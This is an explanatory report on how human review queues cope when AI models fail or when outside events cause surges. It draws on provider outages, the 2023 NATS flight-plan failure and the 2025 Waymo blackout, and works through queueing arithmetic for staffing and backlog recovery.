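# Human review capacity when AI models fail: queue surges, escalation thresholds and intervention triggers

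## Why people review AI decisions, and what changes when the model fails

In human review of AI decisions, a model settles most cases and people settle the doubtful ones. Social platforms use this arrangement to decide which posts to take down, and insurers automate claims in a similar way. Organisations use models because there are too many cases for people to review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. People are still needed because models make mistakes that a person can often catch. A model may miss the context of a post or refuse a valid insurance claim, and language models sometimes invent court cases. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the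 Australian government, would automate reversible, low-risk actions and keep human review for those that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or low-confidence.

Organisations hire enough reviewers for the few per cent of cases that are doubtful. When the model stops or its output gets worse, much of the remaining work can go to the same reviewers within minutes.

### How a case gets decided

When a service receives a case, such as a post, claim or payment, its model returns an answer (for example, approve or refuse) and a risk score that estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the score is below the service's escalation threshold, the answer takes effect and no person sees the case. Otherwise, the service escalates the case by adding it to the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the service picks a waiting case and shows it to them, often with the model's answer attached, and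 the reviewer confirms or overrides that answer. Many services then add the reviewer's verdict to the model's training data.

Content moderation usually runs a variant of this with two cut-offs. The score there measures expected harm, and Lykouris and Weng describe the common practice: the platform removes posts above the upper cut-off, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends whatever falls between to people. A middle band on a scale of harm does roughly the job of a single threshold on a scale of doubt, since the posts near the middle are usually the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. (Only usually. Some kinds of post sit near the middle and still turn out much the same every time, while others look clearly harmless on average and vary a great deal.)

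Reviewers see only the cases the model marked as doubtful. No one checks the cases it decided alone unless the service also draws an audit sample, a random selection of those cases for people to review.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 cases an hour and escalates 5% of them, or 50, to human reviewers. Twelve reviewers are on duty and each finishes 5 cases an hour, so review capacity is 60 cases an hour. Utilisation, the rate of arrivals at the queue divided by capacity, is 50/60, or 83%. The reviewers can take only 10 more cases an hour, which is 1% of the traffic. Any failure that moves more than that from the model to the reviewers starts a surge, in which cases reach the queue faster than reviewers finish them and the backlog keeps growing.

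### Four failures, and what each does to the queue

In an outage the model returns no usable output, so reviewers have no answers to confirm or scores to sort by, and every case needs a person. The service has to switch to its manual fallback, the procedure for doing the work without the model, as British air traffic control did in 2023 when its automatic flight-plan processing stopped. In the invented service, 1,000 cases an hour now need review but the reviewers can handle only 60, so the backlog grows by 940 an hour. Keeping up would take 200 reviewers.

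Even a partial outage can overload reviewers. If a quarter of requests fail and each failed case goes to a person, the queue receives 250 cases plus 5% of the other 750, about 288 an hour, which is nearly five times capacity. The queue exceeds capacity once the error rate passes just over 1%. Retrying helps when failures are random. Two attempts reduce a 25% failure rate to about 6%, and three reduce it to about 1.6%, which is still too high for these twelve reviewers. If the cause persists, a retry may fail too.

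In a collapse of confidence, the model still answers, but its risk scores climb, perhaps because an update has changed how it scores or because the incoming documents have a new format. Many of the answers may be as good as before, but the system still escalates every case whose score crosses the threshold. If the escalated share rises from 5% to 20%, the queue receives 200 cases an hour. Staff can at least notice this form of degraded output, because the queue fills.

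The model can also be confident when it is wrong, in which case scores stay low and escalations stay at 50 an hour. If the error rate among the 950 cases the model decides alone each hour rises from 1% to 5%, wrong decisions go from about 10 an hour to about 48 with no change in the review queue. Even the company that runs the model can miss this kind of degradation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that sent up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour, while the company's evaluations failed to detect the drop in quality that users were reporting. Anthropic did not say how many of the misrouted requests got wrong answers, and the number may have been much lower.

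Finally, the model may work as designed while an outside event makes many cases doubtful at once. A breaking news story can fill a platform with ambiguous posts in an afternoon, and Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a similar surge in 2025. Because the requests for help arrive together, the strain is worse than the hourly average suggests. If 300 doubtful cases come in within ten minutes, the whole team has five hours of work on top of the ordinary escalations. Lykouris and Weng count sensitivity to such swings in volume among the main weaknesses of fixed thresholds. When borderline posts are plentiful, the review system overflows and delays grow. When they are scarce, reviewers have spare time while the model misjudges posts they could have checked.

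A collapse in the model's confidence and an outside event can both cause a jump in escalations, so they are hard to tell apart by queue length alone. Somebody has to read a few of the escalated cases to see whether the low confidence is justified.

### Outages at the model providers

Many organisations use a model run by an outside provider and send it each case over an API, the interface through which one program calls another. A failure at the provider therefore affects them too.

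On 9 June 2025, at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time, a routine operating-system update cut a large number of OpenAI's servers off from the network. According to OpenAI, the incident lasted more than fifteen hours, until 3 p.m. the next day, although the API had fully recovered by 12:30 p.m. Errors peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and about 25% for the API, with the heaviest impact between 2 and 8 a.m. The outage was partial throughout, but it would still have overwhelmed the twelve reviewers from early on. In the first two hours, the error rate was only about 5%. Assuming retries also failed, the queue would have received 50 failed cases and 47 or 48 ordinary escalations an hour, against a capacity of 60.

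The incident of 23 July 2026 was shorter, lasting nearly seven hours, from 7:44 a.m. to about 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. It affected ChatGPT, the API, the coding tool Codex and file features that included image-moderation requests. OpenAI (2026) traced it to network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier and reported that "some users" saw errors, but gave no error rate. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Then the supplier's automatic defences against hostile traffic began dropping legitimate requests, and a second wave of failures followed.

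Two days later, a different cause produced much the same pattern. Engineers rolled back a faulty configuration after 51 minutes, but an automated deployment restored it about an hour and a half later, and service failed for another 34 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). It was the company's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). A review team that stands down at the first sign of recovery may therefore still have its old backlog when the next surge arrives, unless the service has rerun the waiting cases through the model in the meantime.

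An outage's scope matters as much as its duration. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* describes two disruptions at Anthropic on 13 November 2026. The first lasted two hours and blocked logins to the Claude chatbot and the coding tool Claude Code. The second lasted about two and a half hours and also affected the API. The first may not have affected a service that used only the API.

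Not every outage produces a clear error. In an incident of about two and a quarter hours on 2 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) found that a configuration change had used up capacity in infrastructure shared by several of its services. Some API requests became slow to start. Codex relied on a separate component to enforce its usage limits, and when that component faltered, Codex rejected requests as if customers had used up their allowance. If a service sets a time limit for each case, an answer that arrives after the limit counts as missing. A program that treats the false rejection as a real usage limit will slow down and wait when it should raise an alarm.

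### Why a second model is only a partial answer

The obvious remedy is a fallback model that takes over when the main one fails. This can work very well in a plain outage. If the fallback handles the same traffic and escalates the same 5%, reviewers see no surge, but that is a big assumption.

A backup model from the same provider may fail at the same time as the first. On 18 September 2025, errors rose across Anthropic's models for 65 minutes, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) lists only one exception, Sonnet 4.0. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) describes an incident on 6 May 2026 that also involved several models and the API, and took 82 minutes from first notice to resolution. On 23 November 2026, the opening notice in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) named five models and "other Claude models". Switching to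 another Anthropic model would probably not have helped during these incidents.

Using a different provider removes much of that risk, but not the risk from anything both providers depend on. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reported that a Microsoft 365 disruption in November 2026 affected the connectors that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products use to reach Microsoft mail and files. The disruption did not make the models themselves fail, but a service that receives its cases as Outlook messages through those connectors could have lost its main and backup routes at the same time.

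Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated errors would match a third of the time. The 60% figure should be applied with care to approve-or-refuse decisions, because two wrong models then agree by definition. The more relevant measure for those decisions is how often both models are wrong on the same case, which an organisation can only find out by running both on its own past cases.

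The last difficulty is that the two models' scores may not be comparable. A model's scores are well calibrated if they match its actual error rates, so that about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 turn out wrong. Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence, and there is no reason to expect two models to do so in the same way. Suppose the service escalates cases at 0.3 because 5% of the main model's cases score that high. An equally accurate fallback model might score 12% of cases at 0.3 or above, which would send 120 an hour to a team that can finish 60. Or it might score only 1% that high, and doubtful cases would pass without review. The fallback model therefore needs its own threshold, set in advance using past cases.

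A second model helps less with the other failures. When the main model is confidently wrong, the service gets no signal to switch. When an outside event has made the cases ambiguous, a second model of the same quality will probably fail to resolve many of them too.

### Which cases to escalate, and when to act on the whole system

Escalating a case and intervening in the system are separate decisions that are easy to confuse. The service makes the first a thousand times an hour, comparing a score with a threshold to decide whether a case is doubtful enough to send to a person. The second is whether something has gone wrong that calls for slowing intake, changing models or stopping automatic decisions altogether. That decision depends on an intervention trigger, which is a measured condition, such as a backlog or error rate above a set level, that starts an action fixed in advance.

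Moving the threshold is the wrong response to some failures, even when the queue is long. In an outage, there are no scores to apply a threshold to. After a collapse of confidence, raising the threshold shortens the queue but relies on scores that have just changed for reasons nobody yet understands. If the model is confidently wrong, lowering the threshold sends more cases to review but not the right ones, because the bad answers no longer have high scores. During an outside event, raising the threshold releases cases that really are doubtful, so slowing intake may be safer if the cases can wait.

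Reid and colleagues recommend using risk to decide which actions go to a person, and separately setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load passes that limit, the system should add delay, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. They also want reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow or force manual mode, because people who can approve single items but cannot stop the workflow have little control. They are writing about systems of AI agents, which generate actions faster than people can check them, but their reasoning also applies to simpler services.

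The decisions constrain each other. If the invented service lowered its threshold until it escalated 6% of cases, it would catch a few more errors, but reviewer utilisation would reach 100%. Ordinary hourly variation would then build a backlog, and a trigger based on the backlog would go off on days when nothing was wrong. Stopping the model protects people from bad automatic decisions, but it also sends all 1,000 cases an hour to twelve reviewers, as an outage would. So a stop trigger also requires a rule for handling the cases that keep arriving.

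## Two surges that overwhelmed the manual path: UK flight plans in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control shut down, and staff had to enter plans by hand. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco triggered so many requests for human help from Waymo's driverless taxis that its remote staff fell behind. In both incidents, work kept arriving after staff could no longer keep up, and both organisations eventually restricted traffic. The British system was conventional software, not AI, but the case is still useful because a small manual team had to take over from a machine on a busy day and an independent panel later investigated.

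### How one flight plan stopped the British system

Before an airline flies through controlled airspace, it files a flight plan with the aircraft's type, speed and route. NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, receives these plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. NATS software works out which part of each route crosses British airspace and passes that part to the controllers' system.

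At 8:32 a.m. that Monday, a bank holiday, the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to two waypoints on the route that shared the code DVL. To find where the flight would leave British airspace, the software looked for a nearby waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan, and chose DVL. The DVL near the British boundary was Deauville in northern France, but the one in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore seemed to leave the UK long before it entered. The main processor treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as it was designed to do, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup processor, running the same software, then received the same plan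 and disconnected itself too, so both were down within about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have helped if the hardware had failed but gave no protection against a software fault.

In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version of the software would have set the plan aside for manual processing and carried on with the others. A 2021 rewrite had dropped the check that made this possible, so the newer version stopped processing all plans. NATS told the panel that the software stopped because it could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and continuing with many faulty plans could have put wrong routes in front of controllers.

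### What seven terminals could do

With both processors down, staff at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire entered plans by hand at seven terminals. NATS had only enough terminals and trained staff to correct the few plans that the software normally rejected. Its other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but staff there had only learned to make small edits. The Swanwick staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, around 8% of the 700 to 800 that the software handled in a typical busy hour. Similarly, the twelve reviewers in the invented service can finish 60 of its 1,000 cases an hour.

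The NATS controllers' system always holds flight data for the next four hours, so controllers could keep working from stored plans when new ones stopped arriving. But the stored data went out of date as flights changed speed, route or height, and staff had to give priority to corrections for aircraft already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours the changes would come in faster than people could enter them, however many hours of plans the system had stored. NATS also had to limit departures early, because the limits did not affect aircraft that had already taken off. The limits also did not apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions.

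The panel's timeline gives the main events:

| Local time | Hours since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | 0:00 | Automatic processing stops and manual entry begins |
| 10:45 a.m. | 2:13 | Eurocontrol announces restrictions |
| 11:00 a.m. | 2:28 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 12:30 p.m. | 3:58 | The limit falls to 60 an hour |
| 12:32 p.m. | 4:00 | The stored data runs out |
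| 1:00 p.m. | 4:28 | The limit falls to 30 an hour |
| 2:27 p.m. | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 3:24 p.m. | 6:52 | NATS starts to ease the restrictions |
| 6:03 p.m. | 9:31 | The last restrictions end |

NATS explains in its own investigation that it based the limits on how fast staff could enter data. The first limit was six times the terminals' capacity, presumably because stored plans still covered most flights. The last was half that capacity, since the stored plans had run out and airborne traffic still needed updates. The workload also grew during the day because neighbouring control centres kept notifying NATS of aircraft 30 to 40 minutes from British airspace for which it had no current plan, and staff had to enter those plans first. Airlines also tend to change more plans during a disruption to get around it, so the delays themselves may have caused some of the extra work.

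People inside NATS had different ideas of how much time the four-hour buffer gave them. Most knew they did not have the full four hours, but some expected restrictions only towards the end of that period, while the control room was planning to impose them much earlier. A review team could have the same confusion if its engineers take "four hours of buffer" to mean four hours to fix the fault.

The fallback kept flights safe but was much less successful at preventing disruption. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. About three-quarters of the planned flights operated, including 365 that staff exempted from the limits, but the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

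### Why the repair took nearly six hours

The repair was slow partly because engineers exhausted one level of support before calling the next. At 9:06 a.m. the engineers on site rang a specialist on call at home for the holiday. He helped them remotely, but by 10:12 they had run out of options and he agreed to come in for a full restart, which he could not do from home. The journey took about an hour and a half, and he arrived at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure. The first flight restrictions were already in force by then.

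His restarts failed too. Another part of the system still had the faulty plan at the front of its queue and resent it whenever the processors reconnected, which shut them down again. The engineers had paused the flow of new plans and believed no data was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault. NATS contacted its own design expert at 11:53 and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. By 12:58 the manufacturer was directing staff to isolate the plan.

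NATS concluded that its staff had followed the escalation procedures, but that these contained few time limits. Without a set time for calling the next level of support, the decision could depend on how long each person thought the repair would take. NATS accepted that calling the manufacturer earlier would most likely have shortened the outage.

### What the panel recommended

The panel asked whether NATS should expand manual entry. NATS replied that matching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra staff on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months, and would cost £10.75 million a year. It also argued that manual entry on that scale would produce more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a full manual substitute was not justified on either safety or cost grounds.

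The cost argument seems weaker than the safety one. The failure came almost five years after the software went into service. If something like it happened every five years, it would cost an average of £15 million to £20 million a year, more than the extra staff would cost. One incident cannot establish such a rate, and NATS has fixed this fault. But airlines and passengers bore most of the cost of the failure, while NATS, which would have to pay for spare capacity, expected a penalty of about £1.8 million.

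The panel settled on more modest recommendations. The first was that NATS review its contingency arrangements, to keep as much airspace as possible open for as long as possible before restricting flights. The second was to match on-site engineering cover to air traffic demand. NATS had been scheduling its specialists around planned maintenance, so they were at home on a busy public holiday when no maintenance was planned. The panel suggested on-site cover for the busy summer period instead of permanent cover, which NATS calculated would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It also wanted the industry to rehearse major incidents regularly.

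### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. A car may also request confirmation of its choice from remote staff. The automation kept working, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

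Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. When one signal fails, only the cars at that junction request help. Such failures are scattered across a fleet, so the total load stays fairly steady. Suppose 800 cars each need help once in ten hours, at unrelated times. Staff would receive about 13 requests in a typical ten minutes. If a blackout makes a quarter of the cars request help within the same ten minutes, staff would receive 200. Each request may still be quick to answer, but the rule depends on requests being spread out over time.

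Waymo kept carrying passengers for some time after the trouble began. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reprints a San Francisco Chronicle account. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the newspaper that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the following afternoon. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune this was an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

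### Counting the stalled cars

City officials questioned Waymo about the blackout at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

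SFCTA also writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800. The SFCTA figure almost certainly counts stops, not cars, so a car that stalled at three junctions would count three times. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and The Voice of San Francisco also gives almost 1,600 stoppages. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 signal crossings, though some cars may have stalled elsewhere.

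The hotline that emergency workers use to reach Waymo was also slow. The company told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed hotline answers, and officials complained that one response took almost an hour. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, adds that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Those numbers are second-hand, but they are consistent with the officials' complaints. If the same staff handle urgent calls and routine confirmations, a surge in routine requests can delay an urgent call, such as one about a blocked ambulance.

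### Did Waymo have enough staff?

Nobody outside Waymo can calculate its review capacity on the night of the blackout. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But that figure is for 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, and those agents served every city where Waymo operated. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when state regulators questioned the company in January, it repeated its explanation of the backlog but did not say how many cars had stalled.

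On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven driverless vehicle companies about their remote staff. He published the replies in a single file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) and includes a letter from Waymo. In it, Waymo describes a shared pool of agents who each take the types of request they are certified for. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The company plans its staffing using data on requests by city and time of day, and projected trips and mileage.

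This makes the backlog a little puzzling. At 30 seconds per answer, ten free agents can give 1,200 answers an hour. Even that many should have been able to cover a large share of the 7,000 crossings over an afternoon and evening, especially as the cars only "occasionally" ask for confirmation. Perhaps the requests came in very sharp bursts, answers took much longer than usual in the gridlock, or many cars needed more than a quick confirmation. Whatever the reason, a forecast based on time of day and mileage would not have predicted a substation fire.

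Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates about another possibility. He has seen driverless vehicle companies with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Delays can then grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which staff answer requests then matters, because helping the car at the back achieves nothing until the one in front moves.

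The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. It also found no federal standards for this work. Faster answers would not necessarily be correct. The report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

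The companies' letters do describe some ways of coping when help is short. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and can bring in more people, move work to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. This is an intervention trigger based on utilisation, although Zoox does not say what level prompts it to act. Aurora's driverless trucks default to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request gets no answer. Waymo says its cars can find somewhere to pull over if they lose contact with staff. But a slow answer is not the same as a lost connection, and on 20 December cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

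### What Waymo has changed

Waymo first sought to reduce the need for confirmation. It began sending software updates to the whole fleet so that cars would know about regional power cuts and cross dark signals more decisively. It told the March hearing that it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and created a triage system for operational problems. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

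A storm on 18 November 2026 tested some of this. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet in advance was an improvement on 2025, but the storm was a poor test of the triage system because a flooded street can stop a car however quickly someone responds to it.

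### How far the two cases apply to other review queues

NATS lost its automation, so every new plan needed a person. An organisation can prepare for that kind of surge fairly easily, because it can measure its manual rate beforehand and compare it with normal demand. Waymo kept its automation and had a queue of short questions that its staff could probably have handled on another day. To foresee that kind of surge, an organisation has to know which of its escalation rules depend on something many cases can share, such as a power cut, a new document format or a news story. One way to find out is to work out how many cases each rule would escalate if its condition were true everywhere at once.

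Both incidents also involved cases that could not safely wait. Aircraft in the air needed fresh data, and stalled cars blocked other cars. An insurance claim can usually wait until the next day, so a claims team could tolerate a backlog that would be dangerous on a road. That backlog may still create more work if claimants who hear nothing call or file again.

Neither incident shows how well people judge cases under pressure. NATS staff were entering data, so their rate of 60 plans an hour does not indicate how fast someone can review claims or posts. Waymo's agents did have to make judgements, but the company has not published how quickly or accurately they worked that night. Alarms at Swanwick and widespread social media posts of stalled cars also made both failures obvious, whereas a model's high-confidence errors give no such warning.

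The two surges are also well known because the manual path failed, so they don't show how often a fallback works. NATS deals with technical problems every day, and even its own staff don't notice most of them. Only two of these problems delayed flights in 2023.

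## Calculating whether a review queue can absorb a surge

A review team can absorb a surge if it can clear the backlog before the delay does serious harm. Most of the mathematics for checking this comes from research on telephone call centres, where requests also arrive at random and a limited number of people handle them. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) reviews that research. The field's best-known formula describes an ordinary day well but is little help in a surge, when simpler arithmetic works better.

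### An ordinary hour

In the invented service, the arrival rate λ is 50 cases an hour and each reviewer's service rate μ is 5 cases an hour, or one every 12 minutes. With N reviewers, capacity is Nμ and utilisation is λ/(Nμ), which is 83% for the team of twelve. The offered load, R = λ/μ = 10, is the average number of reviewers that the arriving work keeps busy.

Twelve reviewers for ten reviewers' worth of work sounds like enough, but some cases still have to wait because arrivals bunch together and some reviews run long. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy:

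$$C = \frac{\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-R}}{\displaystyle\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\frac{R^m}{m!}+\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-R}}$$

The mean wait is then C/(Nμ − λ). For the invented service, C is 0.45, so 45% of cases wait, and the mean wait is 0.45/10 of an hour, or 2.7 minutes.

Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, here 50 × 0.045, or a little over two cases. The law holds for any stable queue, whatever the pattern of arrivals or the order of service, so a manager can use it to check whether reported waits and queue lengths are consistent.

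Erlang C needs stronger assumptions. Cases must arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times must follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long), any free reviewer must be able to take the next case, and no case can leave the queue unreviewed. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes similar assumptions about review times and shared reviewers for the tasks that an AI system passes to human experts. According to the paper, its results extend to reviewers with different skills only if the skills are nested, meaning that more skilled reviewers can do everything the others can.

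A mean wait of 2.7 minutes looks comfortable, but it gives no hint of how close the queue is to its limit:

| Share escalated | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 83% | 45% | 2.7 minutes |
| 5.5% | 55 | 92% | 69% | 8.3 minutes |
| 5.9% | 59 | 98% | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 6% or more | 60 or more | 100% or more | Nearly all | Grows without limit |

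The wait rises steeply because the formula divides by spare capacity, which approaches zero as the share approaches 6%. Gans and colleagues warn of a similar problem in call centres. If a centre plans for 95% utilisation and gets 5% more calls than forecast, utilisation reaches 99.75% and waits become extremely long, unless enough callers hang up.

The 56-minute figure is slightly artificial, since the queue would need days at exactly 59 cases an hour to settle at that average. Yang and Shen (2026) point out in *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* that an 8- or 12-hour shift is usually too short for a queue to settle, and that unfinished cases carry over into the next shift. Erlang C therefore suits everyday staffing, while a surge needs a calculation that tracks the backlog hour by hour.

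### A three-hour surge

Suppose the model's confidence collapses and the share of cases escalated to reviewers rises from 5% to 20% for three hours. The queue receives 200 cases an hour and reviewers finish 60, so the backlog grows by 140 an hour and reaches 420. At 60 cases an hour, the last case to arrive during the surge waits seven hours.

Recovery takes much longer than the surge. Once arrivals return to 50 an hour, the reviewers can clear only 10 backlogged cases an hour, so clearing the whole backlog takes 42 hours if twelve reviewers are on duty day and night. If the service received and reviewed cases only eight hours a day, it would take more than five working days.

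Most of the delayed cases are unrelated to the original fault. About 600 cases arrive during the surge, and another 2,100 join the same queue during the recovery. If the team works in order of arrival, a routine case that arrives a day after engineers fix the model still waits three hours.

The same steps work for any surge. Let λₛ be the arrival rate during the surge, λ the normal rate, K the review capacity, D the surge's length in hours and B the backlog at its end, including any backlog from before the surge.

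| Quantity | Formula | 20% escalated for three hours | Three-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth an hour | λₛ − K | 140 | 940 |
| Backlog at the end, B | (λₛ − K) × D | 420 | 2,820 |
| Longest wait | B / K | 7 hours | 47 hours |
| Recovery time | B / (K − λ) | 42 hours | 282 hours |
| Reviewers needed to clear it in H = 8 hours | (λ + B/H) / μ, rounded up | 21 | 81 |

Each hour of the milder surge takes 14 hours to recover from, and each hour of outage takes 94. Those ratios depend heavily on spare capacity. Two more reviewers on duty throughout would cut the backlog in the first surge only from 420 to 390, but they would double the spare capacity and shorten recovery from 42 hours to under 20.

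After an outage, the service can avoid most of the manual work by rerunning the backlog through the restored model. If the model escalates the usual 5% of the 2,820 waiting cases, 141 remain for people, and the twelve reviewers clear them in about 14 hours. This helps only if the model has recovered. It also does little after an outside event that makes the cases themselves uncertain, because the model would escalate most of them again.

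The arithmetic treats cases as a smooth flow, although they arrive one at a time and at random. This simplification matters little in a large surge, because random variation is small compared with the excess of arrivals over capacity. Gans and colleagues report a test of this kind of model in which arrivals jumped from 10 to 110 an hour for two hours. The predicted queue matched the average of the simulated queues almost exactly. Any single surge will differ somewhat from the average, especially near the end of the recovery, when the backlog is small.

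### Why a margin for random variation fails

Call centres often set their staffing with the square-root rule, N = R + β√R, where a larger β means fewer delays. Gans and colleagues trace such rules to the Copenhagen Telephone Company, which was using them by 1913. The rule sets the safety margin in multiples of √R because, if cases arrive independently, the number in progress varies around R with a standard deviation of about √R. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) explains that the rule is based on a theorem by Halfin and Whitt. Under this theorem, as the workload grows and staffing follows the rule, the share of cases that wait settles at a value between zero and one.

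With twelve reviewers and an offered load of ten, β is 0.63. Halfin and Whitt's approximation then gives 41% of cases waiting, and the exact figure is 45%. That is fairly close for such a small team, and *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) also finds that approximations of this type are accurate even at small sizes.

The rule makes large teams efficient but slower to recover from a surge. A service ten times the size of the invented one would have an offered load of 100 and need only about 106 reviewers to keep the share of waiting cases at 45%, whereas ten separate teams of twelve would employ 120. The large team's mean wait would also be shorter, at under a minute. But if the escalated share rises to 20% for three hours, the large team's backlog reaches 4,410 cases. With spare capacity of 30 cases an hour, it needs 147 hours to recover, against 42 for the small team. Managers who look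 only at ordinary waits and staff costs would miss this difference.

A square-root margin works because random variations among independent cases partly cancel out. One reviewer gets a long case while another gets a short one, and a busy ten minutes follows a quiet ten minutes. A model failure affects all the cases at once, so its effects don't cancel out. The offered load itself rises from 10 to 40, which the small margin above 10 was not meant to cover, and the rule now requires 44 reviewers.

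Many services fall between these extremes. Hu, Chan and Dong (2025), in *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, model the arrival rate on a given shift as an average plus a random deviation that grows with the average raised to a power α. If α is 0.5, this deviation grows at the same pace as ordinary random variation. They estimated α at 0.769 for an emergency department in New York, probably because weather or a bad flu season affects many patients together. If such a department grew a hundredfold, ordinary variation would grow tenfold and the deviation in the arrival rate about 35-fold. If a review queue grew a hundredfold, the extra cases from a model failure that raises the escalated share everywhere would grow the full hundredfold.

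An organisation can check whether its escalations have shared causes by comparing the number in the same hour of the week over many weeks. If cases are independent and the average rate is stable, the variance of those counts will be about equal to their mean. Yang and Shen cite evidence that the variance is often significantly larger in real service systems. If the model has never had a serious failure, past counts can't show how large a surge could be. The organisation then has to estimate the surge rate from a worst case for each escalation rule, as Waymo's dark signals showed.

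### Slow cases, deadlines and repeat submissions

The 42-hour recovery assumes that surge cases take as long to review as ordinary ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling how many AI-assisted submissions reach human reviewers, avoids this assumption by measuring the backlog in hours of review work. In each period, new work adds to the backlog and available reviewer hours reduce it, never below zero. Twelve reviewers supply 12 hours of work every hour, and ordinary cases take up 10 of those. If the 150 extra cases an hour take 18 minutes each, recovery takes about 65 hours. If they take only 6 minutes each, perhaps because the model is escalating cases that are obviously fine, recovery takes about 20 hours.

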